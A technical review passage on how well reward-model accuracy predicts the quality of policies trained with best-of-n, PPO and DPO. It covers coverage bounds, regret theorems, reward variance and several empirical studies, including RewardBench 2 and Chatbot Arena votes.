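In the ten-answer case it is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, which looks excellent on a reward scale from 0 to 1. How far could the proxy overrate the answers of a new policy π, on average? To find out, rewrite the average over π as an average over π₀, for a fixed prompt:

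E_π[R̂ − R] = Σ π(y) · (R̂(y) − R(y)) = Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y)) · (R̂(y) − R(y)) = E_π₀[(π/π₀) · (R̂ − R)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

|E_π[R̂ − R]| ≤ √( E_π₀[(π/π₀)²] · E_π₀[(R̂ − R)²] ) = √(C · ε)

The factor C is the coverage coefficient. It equals 1 when π and π₀ are identical and grows as π moves to answers that π₀ rarely gives, so a high C means poor coverage. If π always gives one answer, C is 1 divided by the probability of that answer under π₀.

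Fully optimizing the original proxy puts all the probability on answer 0. C is then 0.001 × 1000² = 1000, and the bound is √(1000 × 0.004) = 2, which is exactly how much the proxy overrates answer 0. The bound is exact because the policy now gives only the one answer on which the proxy is wrong.

| | C | Bound on the overestimate | Actual overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
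| β = 0.1 | 985 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Full optimization | 1000 | 2 | 2 |

An ε of 0.004 therefore gives a useful guarantee at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.1. To keep the overestimate below 0.1 when C is 1000, ε would have to be below 0.00001, which is 400 times smaller.

The same inequality applies to accuracy. If a misranked pair counts as an error of 1 and a correctly ranked pair as 0, the error rate on the pairs that matter after training is at most √(C × error rate on the test pairs), where C describes the shift from the test pairs to the new ones. For the original proxy, C is 445 when moving from pairs that the reference policy produces to pairs that contain answer 0, where the optimized policy ends up. The bound is then √(445 × 0.00225) ≈ 1, and the proxy does misrank all of those pairs, despite ranking 99.8% of the reference policy's pairs correctly.

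KL divergence is a poor indicator of this because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Moving all the probability to an answer with a reference probability of 0.001 gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. If the answer were ten times rarer, the KL divergence would be only 2.3 nats higher, but C would be ten times higher.

For best-of-n, C is at most n, because taking n samples makes any given answer at most n times as likely to be returned. The overestimate is therefore at most √(n · ε). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) derives a regret bound with two parts. One part falls as n grows, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the other rises in proportion to √(n · ε). The paper also constructs cases in which the regret grows at that rate, so a more careful proof could not remove the second part.

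Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing answers can avoid the problem entirely. Every method has a regret of at least ¼ · √(C · ε) in some cases, where C is now measured for the good policy used as the comparison. Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit. It penalizes C directly instead of the KL divergence, so a very unlikely answer needs a much higher score to become much more likely. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with one reward model first improved and then got worse as n grew, while their method levelled off. However, the penalty has to be the right size, which depends on C and ε, and a developer may not know these values.

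### Regret bounds, and when differences help

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, carry the argument from overestimates to regret. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer a policy should choose, so they first subtract the average error on each prompt. Let γ be the root mean square of the error that remains. They compare a greedy policy, which always gives the top-scoring answer, with a pessimistic policy, which maximizes the average score minus γ · √(C − 1):

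Greedy: regret ≤ 2 · √(C_all − 1) · γ

Pessimistic: regret ≤ 2 · √(C_best − 1) · γ

For a single prompt, C_best is 1 divided by the reference probability of the truly best answer. C_all is the same calculation for the rarest answer that any reward function under consideration ranks first. With several prompts, both are averages. The factor of 2 arises because the proxy can underrate the best answer as well as overrate the chosen one.

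In the ten-answer case, if the two functions under consideration are the true reward and the original proxy, then γ is about 0.063, C_all is 1000 and C_best is 9. The greedy bound is 4.0, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1, while the pessimistic bound is 0.36. The pessimistic rule's actual regret is zero, because it lowers the score of answer 0 from 2 to 0.002 and that of answer 9 from 1 to 0.82, and so chooses answer 9. The rule requires a good estimate of γ. If the developer's estimate were half the true value, answer 0 would again score highest, at 1.00 compared with 0.91 for answer 9.

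These bounds assume that one of the functions under consideration gets all the differences between answers right. Without that assumption, Lee and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a true reward that makes the expected regret at least

(1/48) · (√(C · ε) + R_max · √(C · log₂|F| / N))

Here ε is the lowest mean squared error among the |F| functions, N is the number of labelled answers, C is a limit on the coverage coefficients, and R_max is the maximum reward. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. In their construction the largest single error is √(2 · C · ε), so the regret is of the same order as that error. The average error is small only because the errors fall on rarely sampled answers.

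The paper mainly examines whether learning from score differences helps when numerical scores are available. It compares fitting each answer's score directly (pointwise) with fitting the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt (pairwise). Pairwise fitting provably helps when some prompts have higher scores than others for reasons unrelated to the answer and the reward functions under consideration cannot represent that variation.

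Lee and colleagues give an example with two prompts and two answers, where answer A scores 1/8 higher than answer B on both prompts. Both answers to the first prompt also get an extra 3/4. Three quarters of the answers to the first prompt are B, and three quarters of the answers to the second are A, so B's average score is 9/16 and A's is 5/16. Pointwise fitting therefore chooses a function that prefers B, and more data makes this mistake more certain. Pairwise fitting uses the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra 3/4 cancels out, and the probability of finding the right order rapidly approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows.

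If the scores contain no such shifts, pointwise fitting can be better, particularly when answers to the same prompt seldom differ in the way that matters. In every simulation of this kind that Lee and colleagues ran without a shift, pointwise fitting had lower regret, provided such differences occurred at all. They also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations, using 800 prompts and each of three existing reward models in turn as the gold reward. With at least 64 labelled answers per prompt, the pairwise scorers chose better answers than the pointwise scorers for all three reward models. With 512, their regret was 9.7% to 24.0% lower.

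Preference accuracy, like the experiment, compares answers only within a prompt, so it ignores shifts between prompts that don't affect which answer is best. The experiment supports this feature, but it does not directly show that human comparisons are better than human ratings, because it used numerical differences and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss to future work.

### What accuracy has in its favor

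Unlike ε and γ, accuracy can be computed from comparisons alone, without a true reward for each answer. It also takes little compute, since running RewardBench 2 only requires scoring several thousand existing answers.

Best-of-2 returns the better of two different answers exactly when the reward model ranks them correctly, so accuracy on distinct pairs from the reference policy is the probability that best-of-2 chooses correctly between them. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n at every n, because the answer it scores highest in any sample is also the truly best answer in that sample.

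The proof requires the ranking to be right for every pair of answers the policy could produce, including rare ones. At 99.8% accuracy, the original proxy makes best-of-1000 return the worst answer 63% of the time. Policy-gradient training has no equivalent guarantee even at 100% accuracy, because the policy can still improve very slowly if the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score.

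## How well has accuracy predicted the trained policy?

Accuracy guarantees little about the trained policy, but it could still predict the policy's quality well in practice if real reward models rarely make the errors that matter. Since 2024, several groups have tested this by measuring the accuracy of each reward model in a set, optimizing a policy against each, and correlating accuracy with policy quality. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how closely the two rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation.

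### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In 2024 Wen and colleagues ran this test on their ten label-flipped reward models, using each in turn as the gold reward and the others as proxies. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. A proxy counted as correct on a pair of RewardBench answers if it agreed with the gold model. They then optimized the policy on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, using best-of-1280 or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the outcome with the normalized drop ratio, where 1 means no loss.

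| Accuracy against outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. It is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the resulting policy, so it would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Under PPO it is about 0.5. Reward models with similar accuracy also trained policies of quite different quality.

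The PPO correlation of 0.61, measured without a KL penalty, is imprecise. Wen and colleagues also compared several KL penalties using the same ten reward models, and the Spearman correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. A moderate penalty may therefore make PPO more predictable, but the improvement is not much larger than the gap between the two results without a penalty.

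### Which test pairs predict best

When Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from the policy to be trained, the Spearman correlation under PPO was 0.65, slightly above the 0.61 from RewardBench's original answers. Under best-of-n, it was 0.64, well below the original 0.75. Answers from three other language models gave 0.53 to 0.60 under PPO and 0.68 to 0.70 under best-of-n.

How well accuracy predicted the trained policy depended more on the quality of the two answers in a pair than on which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n combined a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO combined a top answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO optimizing harder, which leads the policy to write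 answers near the top of the gold ranking, where the reward model's errors matter most.

The correlation also depended on which prompts accuracy was measured on. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other categories. Under PPO, the correlation with the outcome on maths was only 0.15 for accuracy on maths prompts, but 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what the policy learns from one category can affect the others.

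Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts. As the share grew, the correlation fell steadily under PPO but was less affected under best-of-n. Developers seldom test a reward model on exactly the prompts they will train on, so the correlation in ordinary use is probably lower than 0.61.

Accuracy was slightly more predictive when the test set had more answers per prompt. Five answers give ten pairs to test per prompt instead of one, which raised the Spearman correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated noisy labelers, extra answers still helped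 under best-of-n but made no significant difference under PPO.

Expected calibration error clearly failed to predict the outcome, with a correlation of only 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO. This measure groups pairs by score margin and compares the probability the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that margin with the share of pairs the reward model ranks correctly.

The case with ten answers suggests why. Suppose the proxy is the true reward. It ranks all 45 pairs correctly, but its margins are so small that they imply, on average, only a 60% chance that each ranking is right. Its calibration error is therefore 0.40, even though no proxy could be better. Multiplying every score by 100 would bring the error close to zero without changing any best-of-n choice.

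### What accuracy would predict if errors were only noise

Wen and colleagues also worked out how accuracy should relate to overoptimization in the simplest case, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the gold reward and σ that of the noise. The share of the proxy's gain that is matched by a gain in gold reward is then

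σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

More noise lowers both this share and the accuracy, so each level of accuracy corresponds to exactly one share. The relationship simplifies to

share = cos²(π · accuracy)

A reward model with 75% accuracy would keep half of its apparent gain, one with 80% would keep 65%, and one with 90% would keep about 90%. If real errors followed this pattern, a developer would need to know only the model's accuracy.

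The best-of-n results included outliers that did not fit the curve. The original proxy for the ten answers does not fit it either. At 80% accuracy, it should keep 65% of its gain, but at β = 0.1 the proxy reward rises by 1.44 while the true reward falls by 0.55. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over good and bad answers, but this proxy has one large error on one rare answer.

### When a less accurate reward model does better

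In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained policies for relevance, factuality and completeness on QA-FEEDBACK, a question-answering dataset. The reward models were built on Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. For each of the three tasks, the researchers used independent, highly accurate models to judge the trained policies.

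*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* attributes this to steadier training, based on how the KL divergence changed during the runs. That may be right, but tightly bunched scores would also make training look steadier, whatever the reward model's accuracy. The judges were also models, and may have shared biases with the moderately accurate reward models.

The result also doesn't justify making a reward model less accurate on purpose. The reversed proxy for the ten answers beat a more accurate one under strong optimization because it ranked the best answer first, not because it made more mistakes.

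### Nine policies and 12,190 human votes

Both experiments used a model to judge which policy was better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and 32 sampled answers to each.

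To find out which scores on this benchmark matter, Frick and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine popular, high-scoring reward models from RewardBench. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, the answer the reward model scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and an answer at a random rank became the "rejected" one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones without scoring any new answers during training.

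Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. Frick and colleagues converted the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Spearman correlation when ranking 20 language models | Arena score of trained policy |
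|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178 before training, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement in the votes. Reward model size did not predict the score, since the policy trained with the largest reward model scored lowest.

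On the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, accuracy predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank whole language models had almost no relationship with those scores. Skywork 27B, for example, ranked the 20 language models in nearly the same order as the voters did, but it was the least accurate of the nine reward models on individual pairs. Errors on single answers can cancel out when averaged over thousands of pairs, but DPO trains on each of those errors. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the benchmark, therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing finished models.

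Measures from the questions with checkable answers predicted the votes less well, probably because voters don't always prefer the correct answer. The most useful of these measures were accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the reward model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Maths was the most predictive subject. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for answer length and Markdown formatting, the correlations with human-preference measures fell slightly, while those with correctness measures stayed the same. Accuracy on human votes therefore seems to partly predict style.

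Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories also predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues split the human votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and maths. Accuracy reached its highest correlation, 0.80, when they gave most weight to each reward model's lowest category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. This fits the theory, although DPO gives a policy less opportunity to do so than PPO does, because all the training answers come from the untrained model.

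The experiment is weaker evidence for accuracy as a predictor than the 0.77 correlation suggests. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The result also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which several of the same researchers had helped to build. Without them, the Pearson correlation between accuracy and Arena score in the table drops from 0.71 to 0.28. The experiment also compared many measures across many categories with nine outcomes, so some were likely to correlate well by chance.

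### Why RewardBench pointed the wrong way

Frick and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the nine policies. They did not test why, but there are at least three possible causes, and more than one may apply.

The simplest explanation is how the reward models were selected. All nine had done well on RewardBench, so their scores differed little, and other differences between the models could easily have mattered more. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability much less well within a professional team than in the general population.

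Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this in 2025 when they compared scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for Malik and colleagues' own, which suggests that some developers had optimized for the older benchmark.

Finally, RewardBench mostly tests checkable differences between answers, while Chatbot Arena's visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer. Policies trained with the two Skywork reward models scored no higher in the Arena than the starting model. Yet both reward models were among the top existing ones on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark of the same kind, so their scores there would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

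### RewardBench 2: strong for best-of-n, weak for PPO

Malik and colleagues ran a much larger test of their own benchmark, RewardBench 2. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering maths, code, factual questions, reasoning and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Across the reward models, the average performance of the selected answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor, and its maths section was especially informative about maths and coding tasks.

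The 0.87 correlation depends partly on the use of Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is wrong often enough that a good choice among 16 answers makes a real difference. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but these gave so many correct answers that it mattered less which one a reward model picked. With the stronger models, even results on different test sets stopped correlating with one another.

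The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, using a KL penalty of 0.05, and averaged the scores over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. A model trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
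| Built on Tulu 3 8B, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, with different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

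The flipped-label reward models show that accuracy matters at the low end. The worst of them, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. But among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points with practically no effect on the policy. The highest policy score, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points under PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share the base model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on preference data with different prompts also did worse than the matched ones,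 but by a smaller margin.

Nobody has established why the mismatch hurts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on or a related model, which may contribute. In the best-of-16 test, the Llama-based reward models were very good at choosing among answers from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. Their errors may therefore lie in answers that the policy begins to write only after training has moved it away from that model. Poor coverage would produce this pattern, but the experiment did not test for it.

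The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models are included. Calculated from the individual scores, the Pearson correlation is 0.72 over all 17 runs and −0.72 without the three reward models trained on flipped labels. A developer choosing among serious candidates would not consider those three, and would have done better by picking the lower-scoring models among the rest.

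The same is true of benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues scored the same 17 reward models on RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of PPE, and the Llama-based ones did well on all of them. Even accuracy on PPE's human votes, the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' experiment, correlates at −0.29 with the PPO results once the flipped-label models are excluded.

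Malik and colleagues tried a range of training settings and reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. This makes the reward models look more alike than they would to a developer who has no gold reward and has to guess when to stop training. A policy trained on a less accurate reward model might reach the same peak but decline sooner.

They advise developers to train a new reward model with the data and settings of a high-scoring one, rather than download the high-scoring model itself. Developers would start from the language model that the new reward model is meant to train.

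### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on preferences that differ from person to person. It has 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that followed the list and a rejected answer that avoided it. Human raters gave both answers high marks for general quality, but on the user's own criteria the chosen answers averaged over 4.8 out of 5 and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The top reward model reached about 76% accuracy in its best subject area.

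Ma and colleagues ran the downstream test with six reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged the policy's answers against each user's list. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO without a KL penalty. The correlations were lower for two earlier sets of personalized preferences, from 0.03 to 0.14.

| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
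|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but six reward models are too few to support that claim. If accuracy had no relationship with the outcome, six models would still produce a Spearman correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, and at least 0.26 about a third of the time. Ma and colleagues also report confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, which are narrow because each rests on hundreds of questions. Those intervals don't account for the uncertainty in the correlation that comes from having only six models.

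One reward model accounts for most of the disagreement. InternLM2 1.8B was by far the least accurate, yet the policy trained on it was the second best. Without it, the Spearman correlation would be 0.7 for best-of-16 and 0.9 for PPO. This result might be a fluke, or accuracy might not capture something important. Finding out would require testing more reward models. The PPO runs were also erratic. The policy trained on Skywork V2 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on the arts and 0.02 on society, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 before training.

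### Weighing the studies

| Study | Reward models | Judge of the policies | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | Related reward model | 0.75 | – |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | Related reward model | 0.61 | – |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | 9 | Human voters | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | Benchmark tasks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
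| Malik and colleagues, PPO, no flipped labels | 14 | Benchmark tasks | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Ma and colleagues, best-of-16 | 6 | Language model | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | Language model | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the reward models as independent, but many of the 113, for example, share a base model or training data. For Wen and colleagues, the overlap is too great for a simple interval, because the 90 pairs all draw on the same ten reward models. Only the best-of-16 result from Malik and colleagues is both strong and precise.

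Part of the variation in correlation comes from how much the reward models differ in quality. The correlation will nearly always be strong across a set that runs from terrible to excellent, but there may be none across a set of good ones. Wen and colleagues also saw this in an additional test, where they fitted reward models to different amounts of data instead of flipping labels. The correlation under best-of-n was much lower than for reward models of different sizes, which they suggest was because the accuracies were too similar.

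How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the kind of error. Flipping labels at random adds errors that have little to do with an answer's content and leaves the base model and prompts the same for every reward model, which makes accuracy more likely to predict the outcome. Reward models from different developers also differ in their base models, the answers they favor and how they score unfamiliar answers. The results from Malik and colleagues suggest that, under PPO, these differences can outweigh accuracy. Razin and colleagues add another factor, reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's likely answers.

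Accuracy can also look more reliable than it would against human judgment if the judge shares the reward models' errors. This probably happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the gold reward model had the same base model and nearly the same data as the proxies. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by using human votes, but they trained with DPO, so their result is weak evidence about a policy that writes new answers throughout training and can find the reward model's errors.

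A reward model's ranking can depend on the downstream task. OffsetBias 8B was the second least accurate of the nine on human votes, but it had the second-highest average accuracy on PPE's questions with checkable answers, and its policy came fourth in the Arena. Developers could reasonably choose different reward models from the same table depending on whether they want correct code or popular chat answers.

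For best-of-n, a developer can largely rely on a broad accuracy benchmark if its tasks resemble the intended use. For PPO, a very low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but among decent candidates, a match with the policy's base model and training prompts has been a better guide than a few extra points of accuracy.

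## Why can a perfectly accurate reward model train a policy slowly?

Policy-gradient training depends on the distances between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove this by analyzing reward variance, and they test it on language models.

### From the spread of scores to the gradient

For a prompt x and a policy π,

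Reward variance = E[(R̂(x, y) − V)²], with y drawn from π(·|x)

where V is the policy's average score on that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn answers. It is high only when the reward model separates answers that the policy is likely to give, so one reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

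The link with training is easiest to see in a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number θ(y) for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to e^θ(y). The gradient of V with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) · (R̂(y) − V)

so an answer gets a strong push only if it is fairly likely and its score is far from the average. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient:

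Σ π(y)² · (R̂(y) − V)² ≤ Σ π(y) · (R̂(y) − V)² = reward variance

The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient is therefore never longer than the standard deviation of the scores.

The proof is harder for a language model because all answers share the same parameters. Razin and colleagues separate the answers that score within some distance c of the average from the rest. The first group's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the second group has a total probability of at most variance/c², which limits its contribution too. Making c proportional to the cube root of the variance balances the two limits, so the gradient is at most a constant times variance^(1/3).

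*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already linked a small reward spread to a small gradient and proved that PPO has the same problem. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam do not solve it, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch. Prompts with a small spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

### Three theorems

The first theorem turns the small gradient into a minimum training time. Let t be the time that training needs to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. Then

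t ≥ constant · (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to gains in true reward as well as in proxy reward. To prove it, Razin and colleagues also bound how fast the variance can rise during training, since a gradient that starts small might grow quickly.

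*MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse, that the expected improvement under REINFORCE is at least proportional to the reward variance. But this improvement is in the reward used for training, which may be a poor proxy.

The second theorem compares two reward models on one prompt, for any starting policy π₀. The first is perfectly accurate, but its scores all lie in a tiny interval, so training with it can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. The second, like the reversed proxy, ranks one sufficiently good answer y first and gets every pair without y wrong. It gives y a score of 1 and every other answer a score close to 0, and training with it achieves the same increase in at most a constant times 1/π₀(y). A more general version covers nearly any two levels of accuracy, so the theorem does not imply that accurate reward models are usually slow.

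Two new proxies for the ten answers show the same thing. The "bunched" proxy scores answer 0 at 0 and answers 1 to 9 from 0.992 to 1 in steps of 0.001. It ranks every pair correctly and has the same range as the true reward. The "single-winner" proxy keeps the reversed proxy's order and its score of 1 for answer 9, but puts the other scores between 0 and 0.008.

| | True reward | Original proxy | Bunched proxy | Single-winner proxy |
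|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 45 pairs | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| Reward variance | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.098 |
| Initial rise in true reward per unit of time | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 0.00008 | 0.0054 |
| Mean true reward at the optimum for β = 0.1 | 0.946 | 0.007 | 0.563 | 1.00 |

The third row assumes a tabular policy whose parameters move at a speed equal to the gradient. The single-winner proxy, despite being 20% accurate, starts about 65 times faster than the bunched one. The original proxy starts as fast as the true reward because answer 0 is too rare to affect the first updates, but it ruins the policy later.

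The last row shows that low variance can limit the final policy as well as slow training. When the scores are tightly bunched, the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point of 0.555. Without the penalty, the same proxy would eventually lead the policy to answer 9.

By the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose that answers a and b are both good. One reward model scores a as 1 and everything else as −1, and the other does the same for b. For a policy that gives a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.001, the reward variances are 0.84 and 0.004. This policy trains quickly with the model that rewards a and slowly with the other. If the two probabilities are swapped, the order reverses. Razin and colleagues compare only policies with the same initial true reward, so the difference does not come from one policy being better at the start.

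All three theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from a few samples. The second and third also assume a tabular policy.

### When the likely answers are only mediocre

Training can stall even with the true reward and no bunching. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a later paper from the same group, considers a best answer with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and many bad ones with −1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best answer and 20% for the mediocre one, the average reward is −0.62, so both are well above average. But the update to each answer's θ is also proportional to that answer's probability, so θ rises about 18 times as fast for the mediocre answer, and the best answer becomes less likely at first.

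Once the policy puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer, the reward variance is close to zero and progress almost stops. The paper proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest score trains the policy faster because it avoids this delay.

### Six reward models for Pythia-2.8B

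To test their theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on 10,000 example answers and used it as the starting policy. They relabelled the preference dataset UltraFeedback with scores from ArmoRM, which served as the gold reward, then used 80% of it to fit reward models and the other 20%, or 8,284 prompts, to train policies.

The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained on pairs of answers, with on-policy answers from the starting policy for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts and UltraFeedback's answers for the rest. The sixth, "flattened" model was the gold reward with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy-training prompts. This preserves every ranking but removes nearly all the signal from those prompts.

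| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The variances of different models' scores can be compared only if the scores are on the same scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. So Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of all 5,000 scores. This makes the total variance 1, so a reward variance of 0.63 means that about 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, about three quarters of the variance is between prompts, which does not help a policy choose among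 answers to the same prompt.

The policy was trained on each of six reward models with RLOO, using two answers per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.05, and each run was repeated three times. After one epoch, which covered half the prompts, the gain in gold reward across the six models had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. A simple average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain.

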